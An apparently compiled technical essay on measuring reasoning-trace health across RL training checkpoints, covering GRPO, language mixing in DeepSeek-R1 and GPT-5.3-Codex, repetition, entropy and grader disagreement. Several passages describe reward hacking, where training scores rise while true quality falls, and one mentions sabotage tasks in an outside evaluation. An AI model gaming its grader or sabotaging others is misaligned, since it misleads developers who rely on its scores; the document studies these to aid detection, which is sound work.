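# Tracking the health of reasoning across reinforcement-learning checkpoints

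## How reasoning is trained and what can be measured at each checkpoint

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. The trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words). Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a problem several times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be an answer checker, a set of unit tests, a reward model (a network that predicts human ratings) or another language model.

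Scores usually rise over thousands of these adjustments. The traces also change, often in unintended ways. A model may switch between languages, repeat itself, lose variety, or exploit a fault in the grader. Some of these changes accompany a failed run, while others leave the scores intact but make the traces useless to anyone reading them to check an answer or catch misbehaviour. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and can measure the traces directly at each one. Five metrics capture most of these changes. Most of the metrics have several definitions in use, and the choice of definition can change the figure for repetition roughly tenfold.

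### One training step

Much of the published work on reasoning models uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Two terms come first. The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over what it writes next, and a rollout is one complete attempt that the trainer samples from that policy. In each step the trainer takes a batch of prompts, samples a group of $G$ rollouts for every prompt, and sends them to the grader, which returns the scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. It then converts each score into an advantage, which expresses how much better that rollout did than its siblings:

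$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in rollout $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. For scale, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

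In a group of four rollouts with scores 0, 0, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Some software divides by $G-1$ in the standard deviation, which gives 1.5 and −0.5.) If all four rollouts score 1, or all four score 0, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

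von Csefalvay (2026), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, uses this pair of groups to show why the average reward is a poor guide to the state of a run. It has gone from 0.25 to a perfect 1.0, and the group no longer teaches the model anything. He recommends watching the spread of rewards within groups instead. The mean of the advantages is no help here, since the formula forces it to zero, as Manning's *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*, a textbook chapter summary, also points out.

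Two further parts of the algorithm limit how far the model moves. The first is clipping. Generating rollouts is slow, so trainers often make several updates from one batch. DeepSeek, for example, generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 mini-batches. By the later mini-batches, the policy is no longer the same as the one that generated the text. GRPO measures this change for each token by dividing its probability under the current policy by its probability when it was sampled. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$.

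The band restricts increases in probability much more for rare tokens than for common ones. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that describes a modified GRPO, gives an example. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has no effective ceiling because its limit, 1.08, is above 1. The DAPO team blamed this asymmetry for a loss of variety in their early runs and raised the $\varepsilon$ for the upper limit to 0.28. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first RL stage of R1, which is close to no limit. Training libraries log the share of tokens that hit the clip, but that share is hard to compare across runs with such different settings.

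The other restraint is a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy and a frozen reference model, usually the one that training started from. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. GRPO estimates it at each sampled token as $q - \ln q - 1$, where $q$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the two agree, $q = 1$ and the estimate is zero. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the policy now gives it 0.4, then $q = 0.5$ and the estimate is 0.5 + 0.693 − 1 = 0.193. The trainer multiplies the estimate by a coefficient, 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and 0.001 for R1-Zero, and adds it to the loss.

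Researchers disagree about whether reasoning models need this penalty. DAPO drops it, arguing that a model learning to write long traces has to move far from its starting point anyway. The Manning chapter warns that when rewards vanish, the advantages go to zero and the KL penalty becomes the main term still changing the weights, which can contribute to a collapse.

### What an answer-only grader leaves free

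DeepSeek gave R1-Zero one reward for a correct final answer and another for placing its reasoning between the right markers. Nothing else about the reasoning affected the score, so a clear proof and a confused one that end in the same number earn the same score and therefore the same advantage.

The form of the trace can change during training. Every token in a rollout shares one advantage, so any habit that is more common in correct rollouts is reinforced along with the useful reasoning. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested successive RL checkpoints of a small model on English problems held out from training. Language mixing rose from 25% to 100%, and within groups the mixed-language responses scored higher on average than the single-language ones, so GRPO reinforced the mixing. The update is the same whether the mixing helped the model reach the answer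 or only occurred alongside something that did.

The form of a model's responses can also change without a matching difference in score. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), researchers trained two versions of a model on a sequence puzzle, and both ended at similar accuracy. In the version rewarded only for the answer, responses quickly shortened and entropy dropped sharply. In the version also rewarded for format, responses kept roughly their original length. Nearly all of them contained Python code, up from 35.1% in the base model, but the model did not work through that code to get its answer.

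Another problem with the original GRPO loss is that it averages over the tokens in each rollout before averaging over rollouts. Each token in a wrong 10,000-token rollout is therefore penalized a tenth as much as each token in a wrong 1,000-token rollout. DAPO reports that overlong samples often contained gibberish and repeated words, and that this weighting failed to suppress these patterns, which led to unhealthy growth in length and entropy. DAPO instead uses a loss that weights every token equally.

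### Language-mix rate

The language-mix rate is the share of a trace in a language other than the expected one:

$$L = 1 - \frac{\text{words in the expected language}}{\text{all words}}$$

The fraction on the right is the formula DeepSeek used for language consistency in R1. DeepSeek also included it in the reward, which changes what can be learned from measuring it. Counting tokens instead of words makes little difference in principle, but counting the share of traces with any mixing makes a large one. If 100 traces of 1,000 tokens each contain a single foreign token, the token-level rate is 0.1% and the trace-level rate is 100%. A trace-level curve can therefore reach its maximum when a reader would hardly notice the mixing.

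The simplest implementation counts characters by script, which separates Chinese from English but not Spanish from English. Separating Spanish from English requires a language classifier, and classifiers are unreliable on short fragments. Both counts should exclude formulas and code, which belong to no language.

The share $L$ also doesn't measure how often a trace switches languages. A trace that is English for its first half and Chinese for its second has the same $L$ as one that alternates every few words. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) measured the evenness of the language mix and the frequency of switching separately in more than 80,000 traces. A more even mix was associated with correct answers, and frequent switching with incorrect ones. Hard problems might well cause both frequent switching and errors, but these associations are still a good reason to log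 switches per thousand tokens alongside $L$.

### Repetition rate

The usual formula appears in *Mirostat* (2020), a paper on text sampling. It works on n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens:

$$R_n = 1 - \frac{\text{distinct n-grams}}{\text{all n-grams}}$$

The looping text "wait check the sum wait check the sum wait check the sum" has twelve words and ten trigrams. Only four trigrams are distinct ("wait check the", "check the sum", "the sum wait", "sum wait check"), so $R_3$ = 1 − 4/10 = 60%. The first appearance of a phrase counts as new and each later one as repeated.

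*RATIO* (2026), which studies reasoning models stored at reduced numerical precision, instead counts every occurrence of a repeated sequence, including the first. By this count, all ten trigrams in the example are repeated and the rate is 100%. *RATIO* applies the count to four-token sequences and calls a trace heavily repetitive when the rate reaches 80%. It also checks the longest run of a single token and looks for any four-token sequence that occurs at least eight times, because an average over the whole trace would dilute these problems.

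The repetition rate also depends on the length of the n-gram, because ordinary prose often reuses short phrases but rarely long ones. *REER-PT* (2026) reports a mean repetition rate of only 0.615% at $n = 13$ in source documents for language-model training. A large $n$ gives a low baseline but misses short stutters.

Other metrics use file compression, since repetitive text compresses well. *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) compresses the last 10,000 characters of each rollout and flags the rollout if the original text is more than ten times the compressed size. It never flags rollouts shorter than 10,000 characters. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Zyphra, uses the inverse ratio, compressed size over original size. It calculates this for chunks of each rollout and flags the rollout if any chunk falls below 0.05, which catches loops in the middle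 of a trace that later recovers. Zyphra's compressor looks back over 1,024 bytes of token IDs. If each ID takes four bytes, that is 256 tokens, and the metric would miss a loop with a longer cycle.

None of this detects gibberish that never repeats, so Zyphra also logs the share of tokens with very high ID numbers, a rough stand-in for rare tokens. Zyphra reports from operating experience that a rise in this share often comes before other signs of failure, but doesn't say how long before.

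*One Byte, One Token* (2026), which studies a 27-billion-parameter model converted to read raw bytes, shows how much the measured rate of repetition depends on the definition. An 8-gram test found repetition in 46% of the answers from one version, while a stricter test for loops and whole repeated sentences gave 4 to 6%. The paper warns against comparing the two figures. It also shows why small samples are unreliable. On one long Chinese task, the original model repeated itself in two of ten runs, but in none of three. If the true rate is 20%, three runs will all be free of repetition about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Ten runs will all be free of it about 11% of the time, so the paper's minimum of ten samples seems low.

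### Token entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token. At position $t$, with probability $p_t(v)$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary,

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\ln p_t(v)$$

and the logged figure is the average of $H_t$ over all positions. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. For two options at 0.9 and 0.1 the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats. For two options at 0.5 each it is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A policy that is certain of its next token has an entropy of zero.

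In *VCRL* (2025), entropy under plain GRPO fell below 0.1 within 50 steps and stayed there. Quite different policies can have entropy that low. One policy might give one token a probability of about 0.98 and another 0.02 at every position, while a second is certain at six out of seven positions and split evenly between two tokens at the other. The second can still branch into different solutions, so a developer learns more from the distribution of $H_t$ than from its mean.

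Entropy is measured token by token, but people usually care about variety between whole traces. The two go together, at least for wording. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found an average rank correlation of 0.88 between entropy and n-gram diversity during training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. A developer cannot tell from either measure whether a trace depends on the problem it answers, which requires an estimate of mutual information. Nor can a developer tell from a fall in entropy alone whether reward will rise or stall.

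### Trace length and truncation

Length is measured in tokens, and every training library logs the mean. Trainers cap the number of tokens per rollout, so a rollout that reaches the cap is cut off and its full length is unknown. Any average needs to be reported with the truncation share, the fraction of rollouts that hit the cap.

If four traces have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 16,000 tokens, and the last was cut off at a 16,000-token cap, the mean length is 5,500 tokens, but the mean for the three that finished is 2,000. TRL, an open-source training library, logs both means and the share of traces that were truncated. Von Csefalvay takes a wide gap between the means as a sign that the cap is too tight for the task. The median and upper percentiles are more reliable than either mean, as long as they fall below the cap.

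Truncation early in training does not by itself indicate a problem. In *Shorter but not Worse* (2025), over 15% of responses initially hit a cap of 16,000 tokens, but the share fell sharply as the model learned to finish within it. Truncation can still affect what the model learns, because a grader that fails every unfinished rollout also fails sound reasoning that reached the cap. When DAPO excluded truncated rollouts from the loss, its model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 30 to 36.

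### Grader-disagreement rate

Let $g$ be the grader used in training and $h$ an independent one. Over $N$ rollouts,

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\,[\,g(o_i) \neq h(o_i)\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two verdicts differ on rollout $o_i$ and 0 otherwise. For scores on a continuous scale a developer can set a pass mark first, or use the rank correlation between the two graders.

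The difference between the two pass rates can understate how often the graders disagree. Suppose the training grader passes 60 of 100 rollouts and the independent grader passes 52, a difference of 8 points. If ten rollouts pass only the training grader and two pass only the independent one, $D$ is 12%. The split matters more than the total because the two kinds of disagreement suggest different problems. Rollouts that pass only the training grader are candidates for reward hacking, meaning scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. Rollouts that pass only the independent grader suggest that training is penalizing good work. $D$ can be no more reliable than the independent grader, and it misses any fault that the two graders share.

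### The several things logged as KL

A chart labelled "KL" may show any of several quantities. The KL term in GRPO's loss compares the policy with a reference model, so its value depends on which reference is used. DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. A KL curve measured against that reference drops to zero at each replacement, so it doesn't show how far the policy has moved from the original model over the whole run.

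*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) plots the divergence between successive policies. This measures how much the model changes from one policy to the next, and the total change can be very large even when each step is small and steady. Zyphra also measured the gap between two programs running the same weights, the engine that generates rollouts and the trainer that computes updates. After careful work on numerical precision, the gap was 0.00013. A large gap indicates a software fault and is not evidence about how the model reasons.

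Some code logs a plain log-ratio of two probabilities as KL, but a single log-ratio can be negative, unlike a true KL divergence. Zyphra traced runaway growth in response length to this confusion. Its trainer summed the log-ratio over the whole response and subtracted the sum from the reward. On text sampled from an older copy of the policy, that sum tends to be negative, and more so for longer responses, so the intended penalty rewarded longer responses. Zyphra removed the term.

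### What the metrics cost

| Metric | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Language-mix rate | Text of the trace | One pass over the characters; a small classifier for languages that share a script |
| Repetition rate | Token numbers or text | Processor time in proportion to trace length |
| Token entropy | The full next-token distribution at each position | Very little during an update, when the trainer has the distribution at hand; otherwise a forward pass over the stored trace |
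| Length and truncation share | Token count and reason for stopping | Nothing |
| Grader-disagreement rate | A second verdict on each rollout | Milliseconds for an answer checker, a model call for a language-model judge, minutes for a person |
| KL to a reference model | The reference model's probability for each token | A forward pass through a second model |

Disagreement takes the most work to measure, so a developer can estimate it from a sample of rollouts. If the true rate is 5%, a sample of 400 rollouts gives a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a rise to 10% but not a rise to 6%.

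### Training rollouts and probe sets

All of these metrics take the least compute to measure on training rollouts, because the rollouts already exist, but the prompts and settings behind them keep changing. To avoid this, the developer can run a probe set (a fixed set of prompts never used for training) at every checkpoint with the same temperature, length cap and grader.

A change in the prompt mix can greatly change the mean response length even when the weights stay the same. If a model writes 1,000 tokens on easy problems and 5,000 on hard ones, its mean length is 1,800 tokens when 80% of the problems are easy and 3,400 when 40% are. Real runs produce such shifts by design. DAPO discards prompts that every rollout in the group gets right or wrong, so problems drop out of the batch as the model masters them. In *Shorter but not Worse*, the minimum response length rose to about 1,200 tokens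 when the second stage introduced harder problems.

Changing the sampling temperature can also move the measured entropy. Temperature rescales the policy's probabilities before each draw, and values below 1 favour the more likely tokens. For the earlier pair of options at 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.7 changes the probabilities to about 0.96 and 0.04 and lowers the entropy from 0.325 to 0.173 nats. DeepSeek lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 between the two RL stages of R1 because higher temperatures in the second stage gave incoherent text. An entropy curve computed from the rescaled probabilities would have dropped at that boundary even with no change in the model. DeepSeek also found more repetition, and large differences between checkpoints, when it always took the most likely token. For evaluation it used a temperature of 0.6 with 4 to 64 samples per question.

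The length cap affects response length. At about step 8,200 of the R1-Zero run, DeepSeek raised the cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and accuracy jumped.

In the early, healthy phase of Luo and colleagues' runs, the smaller model hit the length cap on about 50% of training rollouts but only 20% of held-out problems. An alarm threshold for truncation set on one kind of data would therefore be wrong for the other.

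A probe set requires extra sampling. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) drew 32 completions for each of 300 prompts, or 9,600 per checkpoint, and found that three measures of diversity fell steadily. It used training prompts, which suited a study of how to recognise training data, but a probe set needs prompts the model has never trained on. R1-Zero used 512 rollouts per step, so 9,600 completions would equal about 19 steps of its sampling. Probing one checkpoint every 400 steps would therefore add just under 5% to the run's sampling. Smaller sets are common; *Autorubric* (2026), for example, ran 81 held-out prompts every five steps.

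### Collapse, reward hacking and degenerate text

People use "the run went bad" for at least three different events, and the metrics respond to each in a different way.

Collapse is a lasting loss of competence or variety. Luo and colleagues recorded a fast collapse in on-policy distillation, a relative of RL in which a stronger teacher model's probabilities replace the grader. Within about 30 steps, nearly all rollouts were hitting the length cap and the repetition rate had risen from near zero to between 0.3 and 0.6. Accuracy on held-out problems dropped at almost the same step, so neither length nor repetition provided much early warning. *Autorubric* describes a slower decline in a run graded by a language model against written criteria. The training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data, then fell to 0.698 by the fifth, and the held-out score fell too. Of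 the four health indicators logged, only entropy declined with the score, while KL divergence stayed bounded, format compliance was stable, and length fluctuated without a clear pattern.

In reward hacking, the training score keeps rising but true quality does not. DeepSeek saw this with a reward model for helpfulness, where the reward rose as performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The text in such a run may be fluent, varied and in one language, so language mix, repetition and entropy can all look normal. An independent grader is therefore the natural way to detect the problem. In a guide to symptoms, Verma advises developers to check the components of the reward when reward rises and evaluation scores fall, and to check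 entropy, reward spread and length when entropy collapses.

The third event is degenerate text with correct answers. Zyphra describes a long, repetitive trace that ends in the right result, which the answer checker accepts. Accuracy doesn't fall, and the disagreement rate between two answer checkers doesn't rise, because both accept the answer. Only a metric computed on the trace, or a grader that reads it, will detect the problem. Zyphra set the reward to zero for any rollout that its compression test flags, even if the checker accepts the answer.

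One run can pass through more than one of these. In the distillation runs of Luo and colleagues, repetitive tokens received larger advantages than ordinary tokens from the beginning because the teacher model gave them high probability. They were too rare to matter at first, but after the collapse they made up roughly 30% of all tokens, with an average advantage four to nine times that of the rest. The paper suggests that the student may have been hacking the teacher's signal. If so, the collapse in accuracy that looks sudden on the charts began as reward hacking when the repetition rate was still close to zero.

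## Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.3-Codex

R1-Zero's reward did not discourage language mixing, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single trace. DeepSeek suspects the cause is the base model, whose training text was mostly in those two languages. DeepSeek added a form of the language-mix rate to the reward for R1, the successor it meant for ordinary users. R1 therefore shows both what the rate can measure and how training on it affects the measurement. Foreign words make up a tiny share of the reasoning in GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released a year later, but that share is far larger than in earlier OpenAI models.

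### The language-consistency reward

In R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek calculated the share of words in each trace that were in the target language and added it to the rollout's score. A trace with a tenth of its words in another language gained 0.9 points instead of 1. DeepSeek kept this language reward in the second stage and applied it to general requests as well as reasoning problems.

DeepSeek also removed mixing from the training data. Before RL, it fine-tuned the model on a few thousand traces that came originally from R1-Zero. It filtered these for mixed languages and used DeepSeek-V3 to translate the reasoning into the language of the question. Between the two RL stages, it assembled about 600,000 reasoning examples and again threw out the mixed traces. These steps make it hard to say how much of R1's language consistency comes from the reward alone.

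DeepSeek added the language-consistency reward to make the reasoning readable. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as mainly a product decision, since unexpected language switches disrupt comprehension and leave users less satisfied. This is a strong argument, because someone who reads only Chinese can't check a derivation that changes to English halfway through. In DeepSeek's comparison, language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. The formula also takes little compute and directly measures something users care about.

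The language reward seems to have reduced performance only slightly. DeepSeek tested its effect on a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, meaning one fine-tuned on a larger model's outputs. With the reward, performance was comparable in mathematics and slightly lower in coding. DeepSeek reports no repeat runs, so the coding loss could be chance, and the effect on a model the size of R1 might differ. Accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition was 77.9% for R1-Zero and only 59.0% for R1 after its initial fine-tuning, a drop DeepSeek attributes to the small dataset. R1 then recovered to 74.0% during the RL stage with the language reward, but DeepSeek does not report a version of that stage without the reward, so these scores don't show how much the reward affected R1. DeepSeek also concedes that R1-Zero's raw traces may have potential beyond the human style of reasoning that it taught R1.

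### What the rate shows once the model trains on it

Once the reward includes the share of target-language words, a low language-mix rate shows that the language reward is working, but no longer shows whether the rest of the training is pushing the model towards mixing. In DeepSeek's comparison, a developer who saw only the stable curve from the run with the language reward would have seen no sign of the drift in the run without it. A trace with a mix rate of zero can still be unreadable, for example if it repeats one English phrase or consists of English nonsense.

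The language reward's effect also varies between groups, because GRPO scores each rollout relative to its group. For example, four rollouts might all be correct, with two entirely in the target language and two with 1% of their words in another. Leaving out the format reward, which all four receive, the scores are 2, 2, 1.99 and 1.99. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as two correct and two wrong answers would get. On a hard problem, three rollouts might fail in consistent English while one succeeds with 10% of its words in Chinese. The scores are then 1, 1, 1 and 1.9, and the successful rollout's advantage is 1.73, the same as it would be without the language reward.

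So the pressure against mixing is strongest on problems the model always solves, and it vanishes on a problem where the only successful trace mixes languages. The average rate of mixing over all prompts could be low while traces on hard problems still switch languages. A developer who uses such a reward should at least report the rate separately by difficulty.

### Prompt language and difficulty

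The rate is still informative for languages that the reward never covered. All of R1's RL prompts were in Chinese or English, and DeepSeek warned that the model might reason in English when a user asked a question in another language. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of the paper, repeated the warning eight months later.

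In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) measured language mixing as an entropy. They detected the language of each line in a trace, averaged the language shares over all traces, and applied the formula for token entropy with these shares in place of token probabilities. Shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give 1.03 with natural logarithms. On logic puzzles in six languages, R1's entropy was 0.02 for English prompts and 0.08 for Chinese, but 0.22 for Hindi and 0.48 for French.

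This entropy and the language-mix rate $L$ measure different things. If a model answers every Hindi prompt with a trace entirely in English, the entropy is zero and $L$ is 100%. If half the traces for French prompts are entirely in French and half are entirely in English, the entropy is 0.69, although no trace switches languages. R1's entropy for Japanese was only 0.01, so it could have reasoned almost entirely in Japanese or almost entirely in another language.

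Harder problems also tended to produce more language mixing. Across twelve models, entropy mostly rose with the puzzles' seven levels of difficulty. Wang and colleagues also tested 18 exam subjects in 15 languages. For a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, entropy was 0.11 in elementary mathematics, 0.32 at high-school level and 0.39 at college level. One exception was the 7-billion-parameter version in chemistry, which scored 0.21 at both high-school and college level. Scientific and technical subjects produced more mixing than the humanities even though accuracy was no lower, so the subject seems to affect mixing independently of difficulty.

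A change in the prompts can shift the rate of language mixing and be mistaken for a change in the model. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese mathematics prompts and 0.6% of its answers to English ones. If the Chinese share of a batch of these prompts rose from 10% to 20%, the share of mixed answers would rise from 8.3% to 16.0% with no change in the model's weights.

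Wang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They used the logit lens, which converts the activity of a model's intermediate layers into predicted tokens. For Hindi prompts, Latin script dominated most layers of the 70-billion-parameter model, and Hindi's own script appeared only in the final ones. They conclude that mixing reflects an internal preference for Latin script. To support this, they report correlations of 0.72 to 0.996 between the scripts in the layers and the scripts in the traces as difficulty rises. With only seven difficulty levels, any two quantities that change steadily with difficulty would correlate about this well, so the layer predictions are better evidence.

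### Whether mixing helps accuracy

Findings on language mixing and accuracy conflict, partly because researchers have tested different things. Mixed-language responses scored higher than single-language ones in the RL checkpoints from *The Impact of Language Mixing*, but Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study of logic puzzles by Xie and colleagues that found the opposite.

Wang and colleagues blocked all tokens outside a chosen script while the model wrote its reasoning. On Hindi prompts, restricting the reasoning to Latin script improved accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms. On English, French and Chinese prompts, accuracy was about the same with the prompt's own script as with no restriction, and notably lower with the wrong script. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing one of them. These results suggest that the choice of language matters a great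 deal when the prompt's language is rare in the training data, and that alternating between languages adds little.

Lin and Jurgens similarly found that accuracy did not change significantly when they conditioned answers on reasoning with denser switching. This makes it more likely that hard problems explain the link they found between frequent switching and wrong answers. One of the four switching patterns in QwQ-32B-Preview fits this explanation, because the model changed language completely when it ran into difficulty or recognized a mistake. *The Impact of Language Mixing* interprets the extra switching on hard problems as a strategy, but a struggling model could also switch without benefiting.

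How well a model switches languages may matter more than how often it switches. Lin and Jurgens distinguish accurate switches, where the foreign text has the right meaning, from fluent ones, where it fits smoothly into the sentence. Accurate switches were associated with better results, and fluent ones with worse results. A developer who finds that a mixed trace reads well has therefore learned little about whether the reasoning is sound.

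### Non-Latin script in GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent, in February 2026. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, evaluated a near-final version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2.

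The rate is 34 times that of GPT-5, but this compares three models at or near the end of training. OpenAI doesn't explain the rise or give figures for intermediate checkpoints, so there is no way to tell when it began or whether it came before any other change. The figure is a count by script, so it leaves out any French or Spanish and may include Greek letters from formulas.

*the unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the figure as evidence against the idea that newer models reason more legibly. The figure is reasonable evidence about this one model, but the rate was slightly lower in the GPT-5.2 version than in GPT-5, so the three figures show a sudden jump rather than a steady trend.

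Apollo's description of the foreign words is more useful than their overall rate of 0.55%. The words were often coherent substitutions within English reasoning, which a bilingual reader could presumably follow. They were also more frequent in degraded states with repetitive loops, though OpenAI doesn't say by how much. The overall rate could come from a few substitutions in every trace or, if all the traces are the same length, entirely from one trace in a hundred with 55% of its tokens in another script. The first would be a minor nuisance for readers, while the second would mean that some traces are breaking down.

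The model's performance doesn't show which is closer to the truth. On tasks in which Apollo instructed the model to sabotage another model, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.88 out of 1, while GPT-5.2, which used less foreign script, averaged 0.75. But Apollo counted the best of ten attempts, which would hide an occasional degraded trace.

### Finding the cause of a rise

A rising language-mix rate does not by itself show that a model is failing. In DeepSeek's comparison, the model that drifted into mixing did as well in mathematics as the consistent one and slightly better in coding. An alarm on the rate would have correctly flagged worse readability but would have been a false alarm for accuracy. A rise could come from harder prompts, language switches that help the model, a habit that training accidentally reinforced, or deteriorating reasoning traces.

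The easiest check is to run the probe set. If the language-mixing rate stays flat on it and rises only on training rollouts, the cause is probably a change in the prompts rather than in the model. The probe set should include some hard problems and some prompts in languages missing from the RL data. It must also be large, because a rate near 0.01% is hard to measure from a few traces.

If the language-mixing rate rises on the probe set too, the developer can divide each trace into short stretches and calculate the language-mixing and repetition rates for each stretch. Foreign tokens that cluster in repetitive stretches suggest a degraded state. Checkpoint averages can't show this clustering, because both rates could rise even if the repetition and the foreign tokens occurred in different traces.

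To separate useful switching from habit, the developer has to intervene. They can block other scripts during generation, as Wang and colleagues did, and see whether accuracy on the probe set falls. Blocking tokens might disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to language, so the developer should run the same test on an earlier checkpoint. If, for example, blocking lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point at the earlier checkpoint and 6 at the later one, the model has probably come to rely on switching. If the drop stays at 1 point while switching becomes more frequent, habit is the better explanation. The test works only for languages in different scripts. If the grader is a language model, the test also needs a second grader, because foreign tokens can sometimes raise the score a model gives.

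A model that relies on switching languages at one checkpoint might still be able to learn to reason without it. Blocking tokens tests only how the model reasons at that checkpoint. DeepSeek's comparison tested whether a model could learn to do without mixing if the reward discouraged it throughout training, and the 7-billion-parameter model did, at least in mathematics.

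## Token entropy before collapse in mathematics and search-agent runs

A loss of token entropy is harder to spot in a single trace than language mixing, because entropy depends on what else the model might have written at each position. Entropy usually falls early and fast in reinforcement learning. Researchers have treated this fall both as a normal part of learning and as the start of a collapse, and each description fits some runs.

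### Why training lowers entropy

The effect of an update on entropy depends on which tokens have positive advantages. Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2 at some position, so the entropy there is 0.500 nats. The likely token leads to a correct answer, which scores 1, and the unlikely one leads to a wrong answer, which scores 0. The expected score is 0.8, so the advantages are +0.2 and −0.8 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

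The simplest policy-gradient update changes each token's logit, the raw score used to compute its probability, by the step size times the token's probability times its advantage. If the likely token is correct and the step size is 1, its logit rises by 0.16 and the unlikely token's falls by 0.16. The probabilities become 0.846 and 0.154, and entropy falls to 0.429. If the unlikely token were correct instead, the probabilities would become 0.744 and 0.256, and entropy would rise to 0.569.

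*LightReasoner* (2025), a paper on using small models to teach large ones, sets out the general rule for one small step of size $\eta$:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln \pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of token $a$ and $A(a)$ is its advantage. If likely tokens have the higher advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. In the first example, the covariance is 0.071, which matches the drop from 0.500 to 0.429. The rule assumes that each token has an independent logit. In a neural network, an update for one token also affects others, so the rule is only a guide.

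A competent model usually gives high probability to tokens that lead to correct answers, so the covariance tends to stay positive. Each update also leaves the grader fewer alternatives to reward in the next batch. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) applies the same reasoning to whole responses: entropy falls when likely responses are correct and rises when correct responses are rare.

Part of the fall in entropy comes from the trainer's settings. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed the upper and lower clipping limits in turn during mathematics training. Entropy rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one. The paper attributes a further drop to learning itself, as correct rewards suppress wrong lines of reasoning.

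### The entropy–reward relation

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a formula that links entropy $H$ to the model's performance $R$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to measured results. When entropy is zero, $e^H$ is 1, so performance can't rise above $b - a$. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the team's summary in the documentation of the verl training library, describes performance as limited by the exhaustion of entropy.

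With invented constants of $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, a model scores 0.7 − 0.2 × 1.822 = 0.336 at its starting entropy of 0.6 nats, 0.479 at 0.1 nats and 0.5 at zero. A developer who trusted the formula would conclude at 0.1 nats that the rest of the run could add only about 2 percentage points.

The fit covers eleven models from four families, trained with three algorithms and no KL penalty, according to Leon Ericsson's summary of the paper (2025). In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual performance gain. *No Free Lunch* (2025), a study of methods that use a model's own confidence as the reward, cites the formula to explain why performance rises as entropy falls.

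The closeness of 73% and 76% is less impressive than it looks. $e^H$ is almost linear when entropy is below about half a nat, so the formula predicts roughly the same gain in score for each unit of entropy lost. Two quantities that both change quickly and then level off would fit such a line even if neither caused the other.

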